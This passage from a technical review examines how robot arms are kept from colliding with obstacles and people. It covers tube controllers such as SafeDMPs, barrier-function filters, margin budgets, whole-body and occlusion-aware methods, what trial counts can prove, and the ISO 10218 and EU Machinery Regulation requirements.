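The researchers ran three tasks on a real Panda arm: moving objects while a hand kept getting in the way, wiping a mannequin while a hand intermittently blocked the path, and cleaning a whiteboard among obstacles. A camera tracked the hand, and the researchers widened the safety margins to allow for delays and noise. In all three, the arm moved around the obstruction and then returned to its path. The paper gives no trial counts or measured clearances for these demonstrations. The method protects only the end-effector, and the researchers name whole-body safety as future work.

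### From the proof to the program

The proof by Das, Basu and Jagtap assumes that the robot starts inside the tube and that the tube's walls move smoothly. The correction grows without limit as the robot nears a wall, while all other influences on the robot, including disturbances and the motion of the walls, are bounded. Close enough to a wall, the correction therefore outweighs them all, and the robot cannot reach the wall.

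No motor can supply an unlimited correction, as Tiwari, Nath and Prakash acknowledge. Their algorithm also limits the normalised error to between −0.99 and 0.99 before computing the correction, which caps it at

[4/(1 − 0.99²)] · ln(1.99/0.01) · κ/δ ≈ 1,064κ/δ

Clipping is useful because the logarithm is undefined once the robot is outside the tube, while the clipped correction still pushes it back. But with clipping, an arm that carries out velocity commands exactly is guaranteed to stay inside only as long as nothing moves it outwards, relative to the wall, faster than 1,064κ/δ (1.06 m/s in the example above).

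The printed algorithm has a stricter limit because step 5 adds the correction to the nominal position instead of to x_safe. The command can differ from the nominal motion by at most 1,064κΔt/δ along any axis. With the same settings, this is 5.3 mm at 200 Hz and 1.1 mm at 1 kHz. Moving the gripper 5 cm sideways at 1 kHz would require a κ of at least 47 cm²/s. Since the real arm made detours, the researchers presumably used a larger κ or software that differs from the printed algorithm.

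The rule for slowing down also changes between the text and the algorithm. In the text, a filtered error follows the arm's deviation from the nominal motion, and τ grows with its square:

ė_f = α_e(x − x_nom − e_f), τ = τ_nominal + k_c‖e_f‖²

The printed algorithm leaves out the final −e_f, so the error accumulates and does not decay when the arm returns to its path. With α_e = 2.5 and k_c = 50, a 5 cm detour raises τ by at most 0.125 s under the rule in the text. Under the printed algorithm, a one-second detour of the same size raises τ by 0.78 s, and τ stays at that value until the arm deviates in the opposite direction.

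The algorithm also multiplies the forcing term by (g − x₀), so it inherits the over-scaling of the older form.

### Keeping the tube itself clear

Das, Basu and Jagtap's definition of a tube requires the whole tube to stay outside the unsafe set at every instant. *SafeDMPs* does not prove that the rerouted tube meets this requirement, and the tube can fail to meet it in several ways.

One problem is that step 2 keeps the centre of the tube δ/2 away from the obstacle, which would be enough for a ball but not for a box. The corners of a box are √3/2 · δ from its centre, or 8.7 cm for a tube 10 cm wide. If one corner points straight at the obstacle, it reaches 3.7 cm inside. Replacing δ/2 with √3/2 · δ in step 2 fixes this but makes the detour wider.

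The rerouted point can also move too fast. Suppose the obstacle has a radius of 10 cm and the nominal motion passes 1 cm from its centre at 0.3 m/s. The software projects the nominal position outwards onto a sphere with a radius of 15 cm. At the closest approach, the projected point is 15 times as far from the centre as the nominal one, so it moves at 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 m/s. The arm cannot keep up and may cut through the obstacle. If the nominal motion runs exactly through the centre, the tube jumps 30 cm from the front of the obstacle to the back, and the printed algorithm commands the gripper to go through the obstacle, whereas a barrier filter would leave it stuck in front.

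Moving the tube away from one obstacle can push it into another, or into the table. In a fixed scene, an engineer can replay the rerouted centre before the robot moves and check that its signed distance from every obstacle always exceeds √3/2 · δ. The engineer should also check that the tube never moves faster than the arm can follow.

Das, Basu and Jagtap instead build clearance into the design. They describe each bound as a polynomial in time, and a solver chooses the coefficients so that the tube misses the obstacles at sampled points. Let η be the solver's result, which is negative when there is room to spare. Let L bound how fast the constraints can change, and let ρ be the largest distance from any point of the unsafe set, over the whole duration, to the nearest sample. The tube is then clear everywhere if

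η + Lρ ≤ 0

The reported values for a mobile robot on a five-second course are η = −0.1, L = 6.1 and ρ = 0.0005, which easily satisfy the condition. But the 2,000 samples reported can't give such a small ρ. Each sample covers at most 0.001 s of the motion, so together they cover at most 2 s of the 5 s, and they would also have to cover two dimensions of space. The solver took 6.6 s, so the method is also too slow for obstacles that appear without warning.

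Das, Upadhyay and Jagtap (2025), in *Real-Time Spatiotemporal Tubes for Dynamic Unsafe Sets*, adapt the tube while the robot moves. Their tube is a ball whose centre heads for the target and is repelled by obstacles. If dⱼ is the distance from the centre of the tube to obstacle j, the radius is

−(1/ν) ln(e^(−νR) + Σⱼ e^(−νdⱼ))

Here R is the largest permitted radius and ν sets the amount of smoothing. The resulting radius is never larger than R or any of the distances, so the ball cannot overlap an obstacle.

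Like other smooth minimums, this one loses more clearance with each additional obstacle, and the proof that the radius stays positive does not account for this loss. With the paper's settings, ν = 8 and R = 0.9 m, two obstacles 10 cm from the centre leave a radius of 1.3 cm. A third at the same distance reduces it to −3.7 cm, so no tube remains. The method also does not plan globally, so it may fail to find a tube even when one exists.

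The tube controller nevertheless avoided every collision in 100 random scenes with 5 to 50 moving obstacles, both with and without disturbances. A controller with barrier functions also avoided every collision without disturbances, but with disturbances it did so in only 86% of runs. The tube controller took 0.037 ms per step, compared with 2.3 ms for the barrier-function controller. The tests used mobile and flying robots rather than arms, and the researchers left limits on the control input to future work.

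### Tubes for motors with limits

In *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), an analytical tube controller that ignored actuator limits exceeded them on a simulated spacecraft. A policy trained by reinforcement learning stayed within the limits because it could only choose permitted commands. Whether such a policy also stays inside the tube depends on how well the training worked.

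For some tubes, an engineer can check in advance whether the motors are strong enough. *Constricting Tubes for Prescribed-Time Safe Control* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) studies a robot that starts outside the safe set and a tube that shrinks towards that set by a deadline. It proves that a permitted command can hold the robot at the edge of the tube if and only if the tube tightens no faster than the strongest command can raise h. If a gripper is 20 cm from the safe set and can raise h by at most 0.4 m/s, a steadily shrinking tube needs at least 0.5 s. By contrast, when an obstacle suddenly appears, *SafeDMPs* moves its tube within one control cycle.

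Das, Buereddy and colleagues (2026), including Prakash, bound the correction in *Learning from Demonstration via Spatiotemporal Tubes for Unknown Euler-Lagrange Systems*. They replace the logarithm with a function such as tanh(5e), which levels off near the walls. One formula turns the position error into a desired velocity, and a second turns the velocity error into a motor torque. Neither the desired velocity nor the torque can exceed its limit.

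The guarantee holds only if the speed and torque limits are high enough. The speed limit must be at least the top speed of the tube's walls plus the largest velocity error at the start. If the walls move at up to 0.3 m/s and the starting velocity error is at most 0.1 m/s, the arm must be able to reach 0.4 m/s. The torque limit has to cover gravity, disturbances and changes in the desired velocity.

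The paper's example underestimates the desired acceleration. It sets the bound at five times the speed limit, or 2 m/s² here, which leaves out how fast the normalised error changes. In a tube 10 cm wide that moves at 0.3 m/s, the normalised error can change by 8 per second, so the desired acceleration can reach 5 × 0.4 × 8 = 16 m/s². A narrower tube raises this figure further and requires stronger motors.

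Like the limits Davoodi and colleagues learned from several demonstrations, this tube is narrow where people repeated the motion closely. In tests on a mobile robot and a seven-joint arm, the controller handled disturbances better than the methods it was compared with and needed about a thousandth of the computing time. But the problem Das, Buereddy and colleagues set out to solve contains no obstacles, so a new box can stand inside this tube too.

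## Checking that the guarantee holds on the real robot

The proofs for barriers, filters and tubes apply to a modelled point that moves as commanded among obstacles in known positions. A real arm lags behind its commands, can hit things with its elbow, and relies on camera data that is late and slightly wrong. Extra clearance can compensate for small errors, but not for a forearm that h leaves out or a hand that the cameras don't detect.

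### A margin budget

Suppose a gripper 8 cm wide has to pass between a fixed box and a tray that people sometimes slide around. The opening is 16 cm wide, which leaves 80 mm of free space, or 40 mm on each side if the gripper stays in the middle. Four errors use up some of that space:

- **Gap between samples.** If the engineer checks the path at points 1 cm apart, the clearance between them can be up to 5 mm less than the checks show.
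- **Tracking error.** If the arm's actual velocity can differ from the command by w, the barrier condition weakens to ḣ ≥ −γh − w, and h can fall to −w/γ. With w = 8 mm/s and γ = 2 per second, that is 4 mm.
- **Camera error.** Noise and imperfect calibration misplace surfaces by up to 8 mm.
- **Delay.** The arm responds 100 ms after the camera takes an image. If the tray moves at up to 200 mm/s and the gripper drifts sideways at up to 50 mm/s, the gap can shrink by 25 mm in that time. Next to the fixed box, it can shrink by only 5 mm.

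| Error | Beside the tray (mm) | Beside the fixed box (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between samples | 5 | 5 |
| Tracking error | 4 | 4 |
| Camera error | 8 | 8 |
| Delay × closing speed | 25 | 5 |
| Total | 42 | 22 |

The two totals add up to 64 mm, so the gripper fits if its path runs 2 to 18 mm from the middle of the passage, toward the box. With a movable tray on both sides, the gripper would need 84 mm and could not pass. Cutting the delay to 80 ms would reduce each total to 37 mm, which would let the gripper through.

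This budget covers only the time until the arm starts to react. The function h still has to allow for braking, and a tray that keeps moving can hit an arm that has already stopped.

The terms beside the tray are added because their worst values can occur together. Combining them as √(5² + 4² + 8² + 25²) = 27 mm is suitable only if the errors are independent and random and an occasional violation is acceptable. A badly calibrated camera misplaces the box by the same amount in every image, and the worst delay can coincide with the worst tracking error.

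*CBF-based Probabilistic Safe Navigation under Unknown Nonlinear Obstacle Dynamics* (Lee, Matias and colleagues, 2026) adds up similar terms as regions in space. It starts with a region that probably contains the obstacle, estimated from recent noisy measurements, then enlarges it to account for how far the obstacle could have moved since the last measurement and for the shapes of the robot and the obstacle. For a hand that moves at up to 1 m/s and a camera that takes ten images a second, the movement term reaches 10 cm just before each new image.

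Their estimate holds with a chosen probability, provided that simple curves describe the obstacle's recent motion. In *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions*, Matias and Silvestre (2026) instead compute regions that are certain to contain the obstacle as long as the noise and the obstacle's motion stay within known bounds. A hard constraint requires such bounds, and measuring them on the robot takes more work than choosing a probability.

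A filter can also tolerate errors by adding a term that makes the barrier condition slightly stricter. How much stricter matters a great deal. In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a user steered a real humanoid's hand towards an obstacle. With one setting of the extra term, h fell below zero in all three trials, and the modelled shapes of the hand and obstacle overlapped by up to 8 cm. With a suitable setting, the filter prevented a collision every time.

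A margin of a few centimetres does not help if the obstacle is missing from the map. Yamaguchi and colleagues rolled a ball through a scene and compared the resulting maps with an overhead video. A map made directly from each depth measurement marked 11% of the occupied cells. A common method that accumulates evidence over time marked 25%, and their own method, which also fills gaps between neighbouring measurements, marked 98%.

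### The elbow, the cables and the load

Most of the methods described so far protect only the end-effector. Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators*, built a filter that covers a whole seven-joint arm:

1. Choose points on the arm so that every part of its surface is within a distance ε of one of them.
2. Enlarge every obstacle by ε.
3. Compute one smooth function h for the enlarged obstacles.
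4. In every control cycle, find the joint velocities closest to the nominal ones that satisfy the barrier condition at all the points.

If a chosen point is at least ε from the real obstacle, everything within ε of that point is clear of it too. Since these regions together cover the arm, the whole surface is safe. The choice of ε trades computation against space:

| Spacing ε | Points on the arm | Outcome |
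|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | fewer than 30 | the filter sometimes had no solution |
| 10 cm | 30 | no collisions with fixed or moving obstacles |
| 5 cm | 121 | no collision when a person moved the obstacle faster |

With a high-end graphics card, updating h took about 2 ms and solving the quadratic program about 3 ms, so the filter could run at 50 to 100 Hz.

Even ε = 5 cm is too coarse for the passage in the margin budget, because the 8 cm gripper would need an 18 cm opening before any other margin is added. The budget leaves 16 mm in that passage, or 8 mm on each side, so ε can be at most 8 mm. The number of points grows as 1/ε², so covering the whole arm at that spacing would take about 4,700 points. Placing points densely only on the gripper would take far fewer, and Wilkinson and colleagues list adaptive sampling as future work.

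Before such a filter can work with an end-effector primitive, a controller must convert the primitive's velocity into joint velocities. The filter may then pull the gripper off its path to protect the elbow. Wilkinson and colleagues reduce this deviation with a soft constraint that draws the end-effector towards its desired position. They also add joint limits, with almost no overhead.

The proof assumes that the arm tracks the velocity commands accurately. The guarantee also doesn't cover the links near the base, which have too few joints to move out of the way. In the tests with moving obstacles, the obstacle was a second robot arm carrying a ball, and the software read that arm's joint angles directly. The experiments therefore show that the filter is fast enough, but not how well it would work if a camera had to track the obstacle.

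In a fixed scene, replaying the motion takes less work. The engineer calculates the joint angles at each sample and checks the distance from every link to every obstacle. How far the robot moves between samples now depends on how far the joints turn. A joint that turns by 1° moves a point 80 cm from its axis by 14 mm, so this joint alone requires a margin of half that, 7 mm. The other joints add to this margin.

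The arm model must also cover cables and carried objects. If a cable can swing 6 cm away from the forearm, the forearm model must be at least 6 cm thicker on that side. When the gripper picks something up, the software has to add the object to the arm model and remove it from the obstacle map, or the filter will treat the robot's own load as an obstacle. The object may also slip in the gripper. If a 30 cm bottle gripped at its middle tilts by 15°, its ends move about 4 cm sideways, which is nearly the whole margin beside the tray.

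### Obstacles that move

When an obstacle moves, h changes even if the arm stands still, and the barrier condition gains a term:

∇h · ẋ + ∂h/∂t ≥ −γh

Suppose a hand approaches the arm at 0.5 m/s and γ = 2 per second. At a distance of 20 cm, the gap may shrink at up to 0.4 m/s, so the arm has to retreat at 0.1 m/s or faster. At 5 cm, it has to retreat at at least 0.4 m/s. An arm that cannot accelerate quickly enough gets hit, even though h was positive when it began to retreat.

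A reachability-based barrier detects danger earlier than a distance barrier because it uses the Hamilton–Jacobi value introduced with the learned filter, now with the obstacle's motion as the worst-case disturbance. Suppose a robot that can accelerate at 2 m/s² meets a person who can accelerate towards it at 1 m/s², and both move only along the line between them. In the worst case, the robot can reduce the closing speed by only 1 m/s every second, so at a closing speed of 1 m/s it needs 0.5 m to stop the gap from shrinking. At a distance of 0.4 m, the distance barrier's value is still +0.4 m, but the reachability value is −0.1 m.

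*CN-CBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) makes such a barrier fast enough for real-time use. It computes the value from the relative motion of one robot and one obstacle, then trains a small neural network to reproduce it. The network learns only the amount to subtract from the distance, and this amount can never be negative. The learned safe set therefore never includes a state in which the robot and obstacle already overlap, however badly the training went. A smooth minimum combines the values for several obstacles. For a wheeled robot, computing the value took about 10 seconds and training the network took 5.5 minutes.

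In simulated crowds, with 100 scenes for each crowd size, the method's success rate was up to 18% higher than the best alternative's. In a test with real quadrotors, it avoided five moving drones, while a collision-cone filter and a second-order distance filter both collided. In another test, on a delivery robot, noise and modelling errors pushed the barrier slightly below zero, and only a small buffer around the obstacle prevented contact. Derajić and colleagues point out that excluding overlaps does not prove the network satisfies the barrier condition everywhere else.

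Both were mobile robots, and an arm is much harder. A wheeled robot and a pedestrian need only four numbers: two for relative position, one for relative direction and one for the pedestrian's speed. A seven-joint arm needs 14, before counting any obstacles. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) describes a newer method that replaces the grid calculation with a search over extreme commands and handles up to 13 numbers. An engineer could use a simplified model of the arm, but would then have to bound the error this introduces.

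### Obstacles the camera cannot see

A person may also reach in from behind a box, where no camera sees the hand until it is too close to avoid. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *OcclusionCBF*, treat every hidden area as if it might contain a moving obstacle. Over the next s seconds, the software enlarges the area by

r + v̄s

where r covers the size of both bodies and the measurement errors, and v̄ is the highest speed of a hidden obstacle. The software then simulates an escape manoeuvre from the robot's current state. If the manoeuvre stays outside the growing area and ends in a state that is known to be safe, the robot has a proven way out. The filter changes the nominal command only as much as needed to keep such a manoeuvre available.

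The escape manoeuvre always satisfies the filter's conditions, so the quadratic program also always has a solution, even when acceleration is limited. Ordinary filters don't guarantee this. For a simulated robot that drives at 1 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s², Kim and colleagues require an extra 0.5 m of clearance at the end of the manoeuvre, which is the robot's braking distance. Each update took between 1.6 and 4.5 ms. In a test with real wheeled robots, one robot drove out from behind a wall. A second robot reacted too late and collided when it used an ordinary filter, but with the new filter it steered away before the first robot came into view.

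In simulation, the robot with steering limits finished 86% of its runs among 30 moving obstacles, and the robot with braking limits finished 70% among 50. These failures are consistent with the proof, which assumes that the escape manoeuvre is still valid after every camera update. A new hidden area can break that assumption. The software also checks the manoeuvre only at sampled instants.

*OcclusionCBF* is also a method for mobile robots. An arm would need an escape manoeuvre that covers all its joints, such as folding towards the base, and the whole arm would have to be checked throughout the manoeuvre. Checking 30 points on the arm at 20 instants against three hidden areas requires 1,800 inequalities per cycle, compared with 60 for a robot treated as a single disc.

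Arms also raise two problems that more computing power won't solve. First, the forearm blocks the camera, and the area it hides begins at its surface, so the filter would always assume a possible collision. A second camera on the other side could see most of that area. Second, an arm with a fixed base can't retreat forever. An area that keeps growing at the speed of a hand eventually fills the arm's whole reach, so the engineer has to decide whether a stationary arm counts as safe.

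### When no safe motion exists

Sometimes the solver fails, answers too late or correctly reports that no solution exists. The robot then needs a fixed procedure:

1. **Stop** along a path that the software has already checked. The robot must have this stop ready before the failure.
2. **Hold** the position for a limited time, in case the obstacle moves away. Holding is unsafe if the arm is pressing on something or trapping a hand, and then it has to release or retreat.
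3. **Replan** with a sampling planner such as RRT-Connect, the baseline that Urbaniak and colleagues compared their method with. The planner must apply the same margins to the whole arm. If it finds nothing within its time limit, a path may still exist.
4. **Ask a person**, and show which obstacle blocks the way. The robot restarts only after the person confirms that it is safe.

Stopping is safe only if the plan leaves the arm enough room to brake. If the solver fails when the gripper is closer to a shelf than its braking distance, even braking at once cannot prevent a collision. The arm must therefore carry out a step only after checks show that the step is safe and that the arm can stop safely afterwards.

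A primitive is convenient to brake because τ changes its speed but not its path. The software can reduce 1/τ smoothly to zero and stop the arm on the path it has already checked. This is only approximately true when a filter is adding its own acceleration, and an emergency stop may brake each joint separately and take the gripper off the path. An engineer should measure how far the arm strays in an emergency stop at full speed with the heaviest load.

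### What trials can show

Trials can reveal mistakes in the model, but they are a weak way to prove that collisions are rare. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the robot completes n trials without a collision, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its collision rate is about 3/n, which is 3% after 100 trials and 0.3% after 1,000. A robot that performs 1,000 movements a day could therefore pass the 1,000-trial test and still collide three times a day. One collision during the trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

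The published experiments are much smaller. The humanoid completed three repetitions without a collision, which gives a bound of 63%. Wilkinson and colleagues report 25 trips back and forth between two points, which would give a bound of 11%, but the arm repeated the same movement among the same obstacles, so the trips weren't really independent. The result is therefore weak evidence that the arm would avoid a different shelf.

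The bound applies only to scenes like those in the test. If all 1,000 trials used boxes on a table, it does not cover a glass vase, which a depth camera may not detect, or a person reaching in from the side. An engineer can learn more from each trial by recording the smallest clearance and comparing it with the margin budget. If the arm was supposed to keep 42 mm from the tray and came within 10 mm, at least one of the assumed errors may be too small, even though nothing collided. The trials should also include deliberate faults, such as a blocked camera, a late image or a solver that returns no answer.

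### Standards and law

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts, both revised in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). Part 1 covers the robot itself, including fault detection, protective stops, monitored standstill and limits on stopping time and distance. Part 2 covers the complete application, including the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings. It now contains most of the requirements from ISO/TS 15066, the earlier specification for robots that work alongside people. It avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be validated as collaborative.

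The older edition has not yet been withdrawn everywhere. ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), for example, withdraws the Slovak national version on 31 March 2027.

One way to protect people is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot must stop before a person can reach it. A mandatory annex of Part 2 covers the required distance. This example uses the terms of the older ISO/TS 15066. A person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at 0.5 m/s. The system takes 0.1 s to react, and the arm then brakes at 1 m/s² for 0.5 s.

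| Term | Calculation | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement until the arm stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.5) | 0.96 |
| Arm's movement before braking | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Arm's braking distance | 0.5² / (2 × 1) | 0.125 |
| Reach of a hand before the sensor detects it | assumed | 0.10 |
| Error in the person's position | assumed | 0.05 |
| Error in the arm's position | assumed | 0.01 |
| Total | | about 1.30 |

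Halving the arm's speed reduces the total to about 0.78 m, mainly because the arm stops sooner and the person has less time to walk. Both distances are far larger than the 42 mm beside the tray, so the margins in a motion planner cannot replace protective separation. A real installation has to use the formula and values in the current standard.

The standard also specifies how reliably a safety function must work, using performance levels from a to e. According to *More safety for humans and machines*, an article by the sensor manufacturer SICK, the previous edition often required level d for everything, while the new one sets a level for each function according to the risk. The consultancy IBF Solutions adds that very weak robots now form a separate class, for which level b is usually enough.

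Level d requires a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours. By the 3/n rule, confirming this through testing alone would take about three million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years. Engineers instead have to show that the design meets the limit, using reliable components, duplicate channels and automatic fault detection.

To count as a safety function, a barrier filter inside the motion software would need a specified performance level, fault detection that brings the arm to a safe state, and validation on the actual hardware. It normally has none of these. If the camera freezes and keeps sending the same image, the filter still satisfies its barrier condition, but for a scene that no longer exists, and a hand can enter without changing h. The proof of invariance covers the mathematics of the filter, not a failed sensor, a crashed computer or a lost network message.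 It is more practical to let the filter avoid boxes and trays, and to have a separate certified system monitor people and stop the arm.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027. It sets general health and safety requirements, while standards supply technical details such as distances.

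The new law is stricter about machine learning. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess safety components whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving" through machine learning, as well as machines with such systems built in. A filter with a hand-written h does not fit that description, but a learned barrier might, although it is unclear whether a network still counts as self-evolving once its weights are fixed after training.

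The European Union narrowed the definition of a safety function for AI systems in an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A system now performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and being built into a regulated machine is not enough by itself. A learned barrier sold as collision protection would therefore probably meet the definition, while the same network used only to make motions more efficient would not.

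EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French occupational-risk organisation, gives an autonomous anti-collision device as an example of AI that affects safety. According to the article, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moves the technical requirements for such systems from the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them into the regulation. Until then, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act. The general safety requirements for machines apply in any case.
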